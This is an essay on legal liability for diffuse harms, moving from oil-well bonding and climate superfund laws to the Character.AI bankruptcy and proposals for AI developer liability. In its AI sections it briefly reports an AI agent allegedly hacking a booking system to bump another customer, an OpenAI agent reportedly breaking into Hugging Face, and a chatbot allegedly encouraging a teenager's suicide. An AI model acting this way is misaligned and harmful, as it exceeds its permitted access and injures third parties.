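Pollution fell. Departing firms abandoned about 3 wells a month, down from about 16. After adjusting for firm size, abandoned wells per lease fell by 65%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69%.

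The evidence on abandoned wells is stronger than the evidence on blowouts. Boomhower could only count blowouts across all of Texas, so he could not show that the newly bonded firms were responsible for the decline. Blowouts fell 51% relative to Louisiana, which had no such rule change. He also found that Texas's other changes to its drilling rules in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural. Some of the improvement came from bad operators leaving rather than from firms becoming more careful, but people living near the wells benefit either way.

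### What the remedies cost

Bonds can exclude careful firms along with careless ones. A bond's price includes the issuer's paperwork and profit on top of the expected loss, so a small, safe firm may be unable to afford one. A legislature can make bonds cheaper by requiring smaller ones, but then they do not cover the harm. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The federal government used to accept a $25,000 bond for all of an operator's wells on federal land in one state, which might have paid to plug one of them.

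The Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Bonding* gives the new minimum bond as $500,000, enough to clean up 25 wells if they are cheap to clean up, or two if they are expensive. The bureau has postponed the deadline for existing operators to June 2027 and proposed lowering the minimums again. The campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense says in *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* that lowering them could expose taxpayers to $6.2 billion in cleanup costs.

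A large company can also escape liability by selling its wells. The NBER summary describes a study by Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than those that had not. Wells that large firms sold to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large firms kept. Some sales have a legitimate purpose, since a small firm with low costs can keep an old well running for longer. But wells produced about as much after a sale as similar unsold wells did, so this is unlikely to fully explain the gap.

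Despite Texas's bonds, the number of wells in the state with no known or solvent owner rose by 37% in a year to more than 12,000 in April 2026, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. Julie Range of the reform group Commission Shift blames sales of ageing wells to ever smaller companies.

Compulsory insurance works much like a bond, but the insurer usually bears the loss, while a bond's issuer can try to recover it from the firm. Insurance makes firms more careful only if insurers can tell which firms are dangerous, as Michigan's tank insurers could.

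Making parent companies liable costs the government little, and the Bestfoods evidence suggests that it reduces pollution. Shareholders need limited liability because they cannot watch every company they invest in, but a parent already watches its subsidiary. However, a parent facing large bills may sell the risky business or hire an independent contractor to do the work, leaving no parent to charge.

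Lenders are another possible source of money. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested in *United States v. Fleet Factors* that a lender could owe Superfund costs if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances to influence how the borrower handled waste. Banks complained that they would have to stop lending to firms that handled waste, and in 1996 Congress protected lenders that do not take part in management. The economist Rohan Pitchford had shown in 1995 that too much lender liability can cause more accidents. A lender that may have to pay for an accident charges more in the years without one, so the owner has less to gain from avoiding accidents and takes less care.

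### Character.AI runs out of money

Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, is a recent test of whether an AI company can pay for harm. Two former Google employees founded it in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued, and the company agreed to settle five cases in early 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January.

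These injuries are not diffuse, since each family knows which company it blames, but the case is relevant here because it concerns a company's ability to pay. On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep running while it reorganises or sells itself. It listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million.

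Character.ai blamed its bankruptcy on high development costs as well as possible legal liabilities. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company was also competing with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The lawsuits may therefore have hastened its failure without being the main cause.

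The threat of liability seems to have changed the company's behavior. After the families sued, it added links to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The states replied that a new owner could reverse this, and that it protected only children the company had correctly identified as minors.

Disney made the opening bid, offering $20 million for a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. On 14 October, attorneys general from dozens of states told the court that any sale should require age checks that do not rely on users' stated birthdays, an end to characters posing as doctors or therapists, limits on training models with users' chats, and a chance for users to delete their data beforehand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract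 omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reported that the company's draft contract for bidders left out all nine of the states' conditions.

In November a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, bid $10 million for the app and its user data. The judge made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. By then 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale.

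Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a higher bid. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney's $20 million bid for the licence also succeeded. The judge will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.ai hopes to complete them around the end of the month.

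Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts of anyone under 18. Kentucky counted more than 2.1 million US accounts whose owners had said they were under 18, but the states think the company recorded many other children as adults. Unless the judge adds conditions, those children's conversations could pass to the buyer.

Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would not take on the old lawsuits, so anyone with a claim against the company will probably have to collect from the sale proceeds. A bankruptcy filing generally pauses private suits. States can continue to enforce their laws, but they have to collect any money award through the bankruptcy.

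The two bids bring in about $45 million in cash. Suppose $35 million remains after the costs of the case, and the company owes $100 million, including its debts to injured families. If nobody has priority, every creditor receives 35 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $10 million claim gets $3.5 million. But if $20 million of the debt is secured on the company's assets, those lenders collect first. The other creditors share the remaining $15 million among $80 million of claims, and the family gets about $1.9 million.

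Garcia had also sued Google, and a family with a good claim against Google would not depend on the sale. For other families, compulsory insurance or a bond would have helped by setting money aside for victims before the company got into trouble. The company's market value would have been a poor guide to how much cover it needed, since the bids total about a twentieth of what investors said it was worth in 2023.

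### Will insurers cover AI developers?

Ordinary business insurance would probably not cover much of this kind of harm. Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (2026) examined general liability, professional liability and cyber policies. These policies typically do not cover mental or emotional harm, often define an insured event narrowly, and exclude intentional and sexual misconduct. A family's claim that a chatbot formed a sexual relationship with a child and encouraged suicide could run into all of these limits.

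Henson expects demand for specialised policies to grow because US courts are letting more of these cases proceed. Judges used to dismiss many of them early, ruling that federal law protects websites from liability for what users post, or that an algorithm is speech and not a product. More lawsuits give developers a reason to buy insurance but also make it riskier to sell. Henson accepts that the scope and price of such policies remain uncertain.

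Insurers have moved both to cover AI failures and to exclude them. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from chatbot errors. But Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, wrote optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers therefore seem willing to cover some AI failures, especially those that can be defined in a contract and measured by testing, but they have less basis for pricing a chatbot's effect on a teenager's mental health.

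If a legislature made insurance compulsory while insurers were still reluctant to cover AI developers, insurers would be able to decide which developers could operate. The Texas results suggest that the smallest would be the first to leave the market. Some of those would be careless firms that ought to leave, but insurers without past claims to study might not be able to tell them from careful ones. A legislature could reduce this problem by accepting a cash reserve or a parent company's guarantee instead of insurance, although a start-up without a wealthy parent company would still have to raise the cash.

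## Can governments bill an industry for its share of a widespread harm?

Character.AI's creditors can collect only what its sale brings in, but a large oil company could pay a government's claim. ExxonMobil alone made more than $30 billion in profit in 2024. Working out what a company owes is harder, because carbon dioxide from every country mixes in the air and nobody can link a flooded street in Vermont to one company's oil. In 2024 Vermont and New York passed laws that would bill large fossil fuel companies in proportion to their past emissions. Both states modeled their laws on CERCLA, and lawyers call them climate superfund laws.

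### Working out a company's bill

Both laws impose strict liability on companies that extract fossil fuels or refine crude oil and were responsible for more than 1 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over a set period (McKean 2026, *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes*). Small drillers and petrol stations are therefore exempt. Vermont counts the emissions released when customers use the fuel. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a company would pass Vermont's threshold by producing about 210,000 barrels a day for 30 years.

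| | Vermont | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Years counted | 1995 to 2024 | 2000 to 2024 |
| Emissions counted | From use of the fuel a company extracted or refined | From a company's extraction and refining worldwide |
| Total to collect | Not set; the state's cost report is due in January 2027 | $75 billion over 25 years |
| First demands | About July 2028 | By 30 June 2028, until two courts blocked the law |

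According to *Pending Litigation*, a survey of these laws by the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, companies in the same corporate group are jointly and severally liable. An unrelated company does not have to cover the group's share.

To see how New York's bill would work, suppose the state finds that the companies on its list are together responsible for 200 billion tonnes, of which one company accounts for 8 billion. If shares are simple fractions of that total, its share is 4% and its bill is

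$75 billion × 8/200 = $3 billion

or $120 million a year for 25 years.

A company's bill also depends on which other companies are on the list. In 2025 New York amended its law to leave out companies without enough connection to the state. If those companies accounted for 40 billion of the 200 billion tonnes, the same company's share would rise to 8/160, or 5%, and its bill to $3.75 billion. Justice Mosk refused to scale up shares in this way in the DES cases. New York has a better argument for scaling them up, because every company on its list added to the warming.

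A company cannot reduce either bill by polluting less now, because both are based on past emissions. Japan's levy on factories' 1980s emissions had the same weakness. *Superfund Climate Acts Under Threat* points out that neither state tried to limit future emissions. The money would go to things like drainage, roads and the electricity grid. The laws might still discourage pollution if companies expected legislators to extend them to later years.

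### Linking a producer to the damage

New York needs only each company's emissions to calculate its share, because legislators set the total charge themselves. Vermont has to estimate what emissions have cost the state, and a plaintiff suing one oil company may have to show what harm that company's emissions caused. Attribution scientists try to answer both questions.

The first step is to link emissions to producers. In 2014 the geographer Richard Heede used company production records to trace 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to 90 producers. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin estimated the economic damage from individual companies' emissions. They ran a simple climate model with all emissions and again without one company's, to see how much cooler the world would have been. They then estimated how much the company's emissions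 had raised temperatures on the hottest days in each region, and used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the resulting losses. For Chevron, they estimated between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020.

The climate part of this calculation is more certain than the economic part. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted a different, widely cited estimate of the economic cost of climate change, after critics found that faulty data for Uzbekistan had distorted it. Callahan and Mankin's figure could also understate total harm, because it leaves out floods, storms and rising seas.

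A more basic problem is that an oil company, a refinery and a driver all contribute to the same tonne of carbon dioxide. The model can be used to estimate the harm from that tonne, but not to decide which of them should pay. Vermont and New York made that choice by statute, and the oil industry mainly objects that states have no power to make it.

### Why two judges blocked New York's law

Twenty-two states, led by West Virginia, and industry groups sued New York over its climate superfund law. On 31 August 2026 Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for them, the first time a court had struck down such a law. She relied on *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York and Vermont, blocked the city's suit against oil companies over climate damage.

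Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act* (2026) gives the fullest account of her reasoning. Federal judges once decided disputes over interstate pollution under federal common law. Congress then passed the Clean Air Act, which replaced that common law for greenhouse gases. After that, a state could use its own law only where the Act allowed it. The Act lets a state set standards for polluters within its borders, and lets people sue under the law of the state where the pollution began. New York was charging for emissions worldwide, which fits neither exception.

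New York replied mainly that it had acted by statute, whereas the city had brought a common-law claim, and that it wanted compensation for past emissions, not control over future ones. New York State (2026) argued in its brief for a parallel case that *City of New York* did not address whether the Clean Air Act overrides a state statute. Sannes found "very little daylight" between the two approaches, since a large enough bill, like a rule, can influence conduct. Shavell's account of liability supports her reasoning in general, but less so here, because a company cannot change its emissions from 2005.

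New York also pointed out that in February 2026 the EPA had withdrawn its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026), Sannes held that the withdrawal made no difference because the question turned on the power Congress had given the agency, whether or not the agency used it.

The Clean Air Act does not cover emissions abroad, so Sannes needed a second ground for foreign producers. She held that billing them would intrude on the federal government's control of foreign affairs.

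On 23 September, Judge P. Kevin Castel reached the same result in a separate suit by the federal government. He ruled on Clean Air Act and foreign affairs grounds and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*). He dismissed three other claims without deciding them, so the government could raise them again. These concerned New York's power to regulate outside its borders and the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden trade. Sannes also left the Commerce Clause undecided, along with arguments that the law was an excessive fine, took property without compensation, and violated due process and equal protection.

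New York is appealing both rulings, as *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026) reported in October. The appeals go to the Second Circuit, which normally follows its own earlier decisions, including *City of New York*, so New York's best hope may be for the Supreme Court to reject the reasoning in that case.

Vermont's law is still in force. Judge Mary Kay Lanthier heard arguments about it in March 2026, and in November *Pending Litigation* still listed the main motions as undecided. *City of New York* binds her too, unless she decides that it does not apply to statutes.

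Congress could avoid the preemption problem, since preemption limits only the states. One bill in Congress would collect up to $1 trillion from fossil fuel companies nationwide. A rival bill would shut down state efforts.

### Suing over a public nuisance

A government without a special statute can still sue for public nuisance, a claim that a defendant unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public. The usual remedy is abatement, in which the defendant pays to remove the hazard. The claim is attractive for diffuse harms because the government does not have to find every victim and prove each injury.

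California's lead paint case shows how far a court can go in billing an industry. Ten cities and counties sued paint makers over lead in old houses, and in 2014 a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to inspect homes and remove the hazard. The governments did not have to show which company's paint was in which house. The court held the companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, and it made each company responsible for the full amount.

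An appeals court upheld most of this in 2017 but limited it to houses built before 1951, because the evidence of promotion did not extend to later years. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, 19 years after the litigation began. Rhode Island's supreme court, by contrast, overturned a verdict against lead paint makers in 2008 because they no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children.

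Governments then tried nuisance law against companies that made and sold opioid painkillers, with mixed results. Oklahoma won a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2019, but the state's supreme court overturned it two years later. The judges said nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product, and that the company had no control over its pills after selling them. Ohio's supreme court ended a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains in 2024, because state legislation on defective products had abolished such nuisance claims. In West Virginia, a trial judge rejected a case against drug distributors in 2022, but a federal appeals court revived it in 2025.

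Even so, opioid companies agreed to pay more than $50 billion in settlements. Thousands of governments had sued, and a company facing that many trials may prefer to pay even if it expects to win many. Nuisance law can therefore raise a lot of money without clear rules on who owes what, but how much a company pays depends heavily on its lawyers and on which state sues it.

Social media companies now face similar claims. School districts have sued them over harm to pupils' mental health, and in November 2024 a federal judge in California let most of the districts' nuisance claims go forward. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state's nuisance claim went to a judge instead of the jury.

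Some objections that defeated the opioid claims would be weaker against an AI developer. Johnson & Johnson could not take back pills that patients already had, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers produces every answer itself and can change the model or close an account at any time. A developer that lets people download its model has less control, like the paint makers in Rhode Island. The California case also suggests that evidence of what a developer knew and how it advertised its model would matter more than its market share.

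### Boulder's case against the oil companies

The Supreme Court may soon settle whether states can use nuisance and similar claims against fossil fuel companies. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor Energy in 2018 to recover the costs of climate change, accusing them of misleading the public. Colorado's supreme court let the case proceed, disagreeing with the Second Circuit. Maryland's highest court has since upheld the dismissal of similar suits there.

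The justices heard *Suncor v. Boulder* on 5 October 2026. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, warned that 90,000 municipalities could each start making energy policy by asking juries for damages. Justice Brett Kavanaugh cited a "wall of precedent" treating air and water pollution as a federal matter. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case with the tobacco and opioid suits and asked what made this one different, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026).

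Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, so the court could split 4–4. Boulder's case would then go ahead in Colorado, but other states would have no national rule to follow. The justices might also decide it is too early to hear the case. Kusnetz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the outcome. The court had not ruled by early December.

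Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, said that if somebody in California releases a computer virus that does mass damage in Colorado, nobody thinks that only federal law can provide a remedy. The companies' strongest precedents concern air and water. A ruling for them based on those precedents would probably leave states free to act against harm that software carries across their borders. A broader ruling, that states cannot charge for conduct spread around the world, would be much worse for any state trying to bill AI developers.

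### An AI Superfund

In *Building an AI Superfund* (2024), law professor Kevin Frazier proposed applying Vermont's approach to AI. If cyberattacks rose over several years and a meaningful fraction could be traced to advances in AI, the developers of the most advanced models would pay part of the public cost of recovery. Large companies that replaced workers with AI too quickly would help pay for retraining and support for families. Frazier thought dividing the bill might be easier than people expect because a handful of developers dominate the market.

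He also called the link between AI and the harm "a big assumption" and advised other states to watch Vermont first. At the time, he expected Vermont to have its damage figures by January 2025, two years before the current deadline.

An AI Superfund would face some of the objections that New York faced, but not all of them.

| Objection | In the New York cases | For an AI Superfund |
|---|---|---|
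| Clean Air Act | Succeeded | Does not apply |
| Foreign affairs | Succeeded | Returns if a state bills for activity worldwide |
| Commerce Clause | Undecided | Returns, but is weaker if a state counts only local use |
| Due process and takings | Undecided | Returns if a state bills for models released before the law |
| Excessive fines | Undecided | Returns if the bill far exceeds any reasonable estimate of harm |

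Both rulings rested mainly on the Clean Air Act, and Congress has passed no similar law for AI. If it did, Sannes's reasoning about the EPA suggests that states could lose their power to charge developers even if a new federal agency did nothing. An executive order alone cannot override state law, but in December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

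A state could avoid much of the foreign affairs and Commerce Clause trouble by charging AI developers only for use within its borders. This approach would not suit climate damage, because carbon dioxide warms Vermont equally wherever it is emitted, and counting only local emissions would miss nearly all of the cause. AI developers, however, usually know roughly where their paying customers are and could report sales by state. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the pork came from other states, which suggests that a law can affect outsiders without breaching the Commerce Clause. But local sales are a poor guide to harm from cyberattacks, because the attacker may be in another country, so a bill based on those sales may not match the harm.

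Retroactivity is easier to avoid with AI. Fossil fuel companies had been selling oil for over a century before Vermont acted, while most AI harms that Frazier describes have yet to happen. A state could announce the charge in advance and apply it only to later models. Developers could then reduce the charge by changing their behaviour, which fossil fuel companies cannot do under the climate laws.

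### Can anyone work out AI's share?

Suppose a state spends $100 million a year repairing the damage from cyberattacks, and five years later it spends $160 million. AI might account for anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths of the $60 million increase. Better reporting and more computers to attack could explain the rest. The AI share of the bill would then be between $12 million and $48 million, and a developer with 30% of the market would owe between $3.6 million and $14.4 million.

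That range is no wider than Callahan and Mankin's for Chevron, but they calculated theirs by removing Chevron's emissions from a climate model and comparing the results with decades of temperature records. Nobody has a comparable model of what criminals would have done without AI. Economists also cannot easily compare places with and without AI, because the same models reached almost every state at the same time. AI also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, and a fair bill would have to subtract those benefits.

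Dividing the bill among developers would be harder than Frazier suggests. He counted 45 widely used models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but a developer's number of models or users is a poor measure of how often criminals use its models. An attacker may well prefer a downloadable model with its safeguards removed.

Developers' records would be better evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in cyberattacks on about 30 organisations. But charging developers for the misuse they report would penalise those that search hardest for it, much as higher premiums gave Michigan's tank owners a reason not to report leaks. A state would need to require the same monitoring from every developer, or let outside investigators do it.

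Job losses are easier to count, but their causes are harder to identify. Economists can compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it cannot. This shows whether one group is falling behind, but not how many jobs were lost in total, since some workers move from the first group to the second. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers announcing mass layoffs whether AI or automation was a reason, but a company that expected a bill would have an incentive to say no.

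Economists would also question how much of the loss is an externality. If a firm replaces ten workers with software and cuts its prices, its customers gain some of what the workers lose. The case for a charge is stronger for the resulting public costs, such as unemployment benefits and retraining. American states already charge employers for some of these costs, because a firm's unemployment insurance tax generally rises when more of its former workers claim benefits, whether AI, a recession or bad management caused the layoffs. Raising that tax or removing its cap would be a simpler way to make firms consider the cost of sudden layoffs than calculating AI's share of unemployment.

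A state could measure the cost of cyberattacks before deciding whom to charge. Maine and Maryland have done this for climate change, each setting aside $600,000 to study what emissions have cost. A similar study of AI would not raise money, but it would show whether the uncertainty in a bill is closer to 10% or to a factor of ten.

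## Should the developer, the business using the model or the user pay?

A state that wanted to bill AI companies for cyberattacks would first have to choose which companies. The developer trains the model, a host rents out the computers it runs on, a deployer builds it into a product or uses it on others, and a user gives it instructions. One company can fill several of these roles. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google was the developer, host and deployer, and the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers. The choice is harder when a different company fills each role.

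### Superfund's list of parties applied to AI

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a case in Australia in which a user asked an AI agent, a program that can act on websites and accounts, to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. The agent, the model inside it and the computers it runs on could each come from a different company. For waste sites, Superfund makes owners, operators, arrangers and transporters pay, and most parties in the AI chain resemble one of these.

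| AI party | Closest match at a waste site | Result under Superfund's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developer selling access to its model | Shell, which supplied chemicals at Arvin | Not liable for spills it merely expected |
| Host | The railroads that leased out land at Arvin | Liable as an owner, without fault |
| Deployer | Brown & Bryant, which ran the site | Liable as an operator |
| User | A factory that sends its waste away | Liable as an arranger if it meant to dispose of the waste |

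Copying Superfund's list of liable parties would charge cloud hosts and miss many developers, which seems backwards. Superfund charges landowners partly because the contamination is on their land and somebody has to clean it up. A cloud company may have thousands of customers and know little about what each one does, although it can cut off a customer after a warning. A developer has much more control over its model than Shell had over its chemicals, especially if the model runs on the developer's servers.

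### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 200 businesses use the same model, and a flaw in it can expose their customers' files. The developer could fix the flaw once for $2 million, while a separate safeguard at each business would cost $50,000, or $10 million in total. Making the developer liable would provide the same protection for a fifth of the cost.

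Who should pay depends on the harm. A lender that screens applicants with a general-purpose model can compare its decisions with its own repayment records, which the developer does not have. Scammers could most easily prevent the harm they cause, but they are hard to find and often have no money, so the next best choice is the company that runs their accounts, which may notice thousands of similar messages. In the fitness class case, the user could hardly have expected a hack. The developer could train its models not to break into systems, and the deployer could limit what the agent could do. Anat Lior, who proposed market-share liability for AI, told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

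Companies could in theory correct a bad liability rule by contract. If the law held the 200 businesses liable, they could pay the developer $2 million to fix the flaw. But they would have to organise, and the developer usually writes the terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers use these contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants states to void such clauses. This would protect small deployers, but it would also stop a well-informed bank from accepting a risk it can manage in return for a lower price.

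### The case for strict liability on developers

Law professor Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should pay for the harm those models cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts look at how someone carried out an activity and seldom ask whether it was worth doing. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip justified the risk of taking a large SUV. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability if somebody bypassed its safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Under strict liability, the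 developer would have to count that risk when deciding whether to release the model.

Kevin Frazier, who had proposed the AI Superfund, later objected that the norms of AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law, and that differing state rules would hurt small developers. Weil responded to him in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). Weil's earlier essay treated the lack of settled norms as a reason for strict liability. If nobody yet knows which precautions are adequate, a developer can follow best practice and still endanger the public.

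Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for. To account for them, Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in cases that could easily have been much worse. His example is an AI system that manipulates patients into joining a risky drug trial. If a court can collect at most $10 billion from a developer in one case, and there are 1,000 such near misses for each catastrophe, the damages can together account for a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion (1,000 × $10 billion). With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion. Courts would also have to estimate a disaster that did not happen.

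Weil accepts that nobody could bring a tort suit over election interference or the spread of misinformation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, reached a similar conclusion because such harms rarely involve a concrete injury or damaged property. They added that courts rarely expand the list of abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability, and usually do not apply that liability to a manufacturer that has already sold the dangerous object. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

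Supporters have therefore turned to legislatures. In a statement on a US Senate website, Mackenzie Arnold recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold noted that Congress had already done something similar for releases of hazardous chemicals. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argued for strict liability after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible.

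### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* turned this argument into a template that any state could adopt. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- serious injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
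- more than $1 billion of property damage

Under the bill, deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over 12 months. The bill would cover only companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a single training run and control a model capable of such harm. Because the threshold applies to the company, one large run would also bring its smaller models under the rule. A company that trained equally dangerous models more efficiently could stay outside it. The bill would exempt hosts, deployers, users and universities, though other laws would still apply to them.

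Developers in the same chain would be jointly and severally liable. Suppose one large developer trains a model, another improves its hacking skills, and an attacker uses it to do $3 billion of damage. Victims could collect the full $3 billion from the original developer. If a court found the original developer 40% responsible, that developer could recover $1.8 billion from the other. But if a small start-up had made the changes, it would be exempt, and the original developer would bear the $1.8 billion unless another law let it recover the money. Under Superfund, solvent liable parties likewise pay the shares of missing ones.

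The bill would not cover most diffuse harm. Because it adds up harm over 12 months, it could cover 100 separate deaths, but somebody would still have to prove that the model caused them. If low-quality AI content wasted $10 worth of time for each of 300 million people, the loss would total $3 billion, but the bill would not cover it because wasted time is neither an injury nor property damage.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion template, sets no minimum size of harm. It would treat advanced models as products and make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for harm that they helped cause through a defective model. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably foresee. The bill would help the customer whose files leaked, but it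 would do little for people harmed by worse information, because product liability mostly covers injury and property damage.

### Would developers stop looking for risks?

Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability, but his most serious worry applies to both kinds of liability. If a developer tests for a danger and finds one, it creates documents that can help plaintiffs prove that the model caused their harm and that the company knew about the risk, whereas a developer that never looked has no such documents. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect lawyers to have a "historic paper trail" to use against AI companies. The problem is worse for AI than for most products because the public depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

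Strict liability would solve only part of this problem. Plaintiffs would not need to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still lead juries to award more, and evidence that the model caused the harm would matter even more. Suppose a model helps an attacker do $100 million of damage. If it runs on the developer's servers, victims have an 80% chance of proving from the logs that the attacker used it. If the developer lets people download it, the chance is 10%. The developer's expected liability is $80 million in the first case and $10 million in the second, so strict liability would favour the riskier release. Under negligence, a jury could find that release itself careless.

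Legislatures could give developers more reason to look for harm. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would require developers to keep test results and incident reports for six years, and courts could presume that any missing records were unfavourable to the developer. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm or to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had not hired outside investigators. He doubts that this would be enough and wants regulators to require testing before any harm occurs. I think he is right, because a court can only penalise a developer for failing to look for harm after somebody has found it by other means.

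Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a dangerous model. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and a court could apply the same reasoning to a model. He would also let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, so that families would not need expert evidence about how the company trained the chatbot.

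His other argument for negligence concerns developers that could not pay for a disaster. In his example, a developer worth $5 billion has a model that could do $200 billion of harm, and the developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows, in millions of dollars, the cost of each programme plus the developer's own expected loss. Under negligence, a developer that meets the court's standard owes nothing.

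| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Strict liability | Negligence, court expects "advanced" | Negligence, court expects "comprehensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, because it can lose only $5 billion and ignores any harm beyond that. Under negligence, it adopts the advanced programme if courts expect it, because that is its cheapest option. If courts expect the comprehensive programme, the developer chooses the basic one and risks liability. The comprehensive programme is best for society, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Negligence therefore helps here, but less than Ramakrishnan suggests,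 and neither rule leads the developer to take the right amount of care.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that lets people download a model's weights cannot monitor how they use the model, correct their copies or take them back. It can easily prevent harm only before release, by testing the model and deciding whether to publish the weights. After that, whoever runs the model is better placed to prevent harm.

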